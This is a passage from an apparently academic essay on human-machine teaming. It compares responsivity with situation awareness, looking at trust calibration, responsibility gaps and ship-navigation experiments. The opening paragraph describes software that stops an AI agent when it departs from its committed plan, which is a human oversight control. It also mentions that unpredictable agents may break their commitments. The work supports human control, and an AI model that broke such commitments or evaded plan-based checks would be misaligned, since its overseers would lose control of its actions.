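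An agent's commitment to a plan could help even a developer who isn't watching. If the agent has committed to changing three files, ordinary software can stop it when it tries to change a fourth or run a script on the database. The developer then only has to examine that departure instead of reading every action. Miller's proposal to move explanation into planning would reduce the operator's reading in much the same way.

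However, the faults that make a machine hard to supervise also make it a poor teammate. An agent that does not recognise its own limits cannot warn its teammates about them, and an unpredictable agent may break its commitments. Tsamados and colleagues acknowledge that shared understanding is probably the hardest requirement for foundation models to meet, and that supervision could again become the main approach if AI systems became more predictable and easier to explain.

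There is little evidence from real work either way. Tsamados and colleagues cite a review by O'Neill and others of 76 experiments on human-machine teams, which found a severe lack of testing in real settings. Most of the experiments used short laboratory simulations, and Tsamados and colleagues give the drone task as an example. The field also lacks clear measures of whether a team behaves lawfully, which matters as much for control as whether it finishes the job. They add that AI may be too unpredictable to use in some situations, even with a person in control.

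### Trust, responsibility and the record of SA

A responsive machine may win more trust than it deserves. A helpful manner shows that the machine has adjusted to the person, but not that its advice is right. In the drone experiment with human pilots, people who believed their pilot was software rated the pilot as a better team member than the others did. The software did not exist, so these ratings cannot have reflected its abilities. (Afterwards, 90% of them said they had suspected that the pilot was human, but the wording of the question may have prompted that answer.)

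Chiou and Lee could reply that a responsive machine also warns people about its limits, which should lower their trust when it needs to be lower, but a machine can only warn about limits it can detect. The software in Tempe never recognised the pedestrian, so it could not have warned the operator about that error. Researchers could test whether responsivity improves calibration by giving people responsive and unresponsive versions of both an accurate aid and an inaccurate one. Responsivity would be harmful if it led people to accept more of the inaccurate aid's wrong advice.

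Calling a machine a teammate may also obscure who is responsible. Tsamados and colleagues argue that the system itself cannot be morally accountable, and that operators should bear less responsibility when the system leaves them less able to act. That is fair to operators, but someone else must then take on the remaining responsibility, or there will be a responsibility gap.

Responsibility can remain clear in a team. A ship's crew works as a team, and everyone on board knows that the captain is in command. If the collision-avoidance system can slow the ship or refer an order to the captain, the shipping company should record who approved these responses and who can switch them off. Chiou and Lee's collaboration criterion requires a clear division of tasks, but it would be more useful for meaningful human control if it also required a named person to answer for each task the machine performs.

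Designing for SA has a much longer record than designing for responsivity. Endsley's 2021 review covered 243 studies of two SA measures alone, whereas the evidence for the responsivity criteria is a literature search, a survey and some pilot data. Chiou and Lee present responsivity as a concept that, like SA, could guide design and evaluation, and the comparison is fair as an ambition. For now, a shipping company has better reason to pay for a display that has improved both SA and safety in trials than for a system with a high responsivity score.

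The company could also compare the two approaches by giving one group of navigators the reporting system from the harbour example and another group the responsive system. The responsive group may have fewer collisions but score lower on SAGAT, because they no longer have to judge a safe speed. The experimenter could then disable the automatic slowing without warning and see whether that group notices in time. If not, the company should have navigators regularly set the ship's speed themselves, or make a failure of the automatic slowing impossible to miss.
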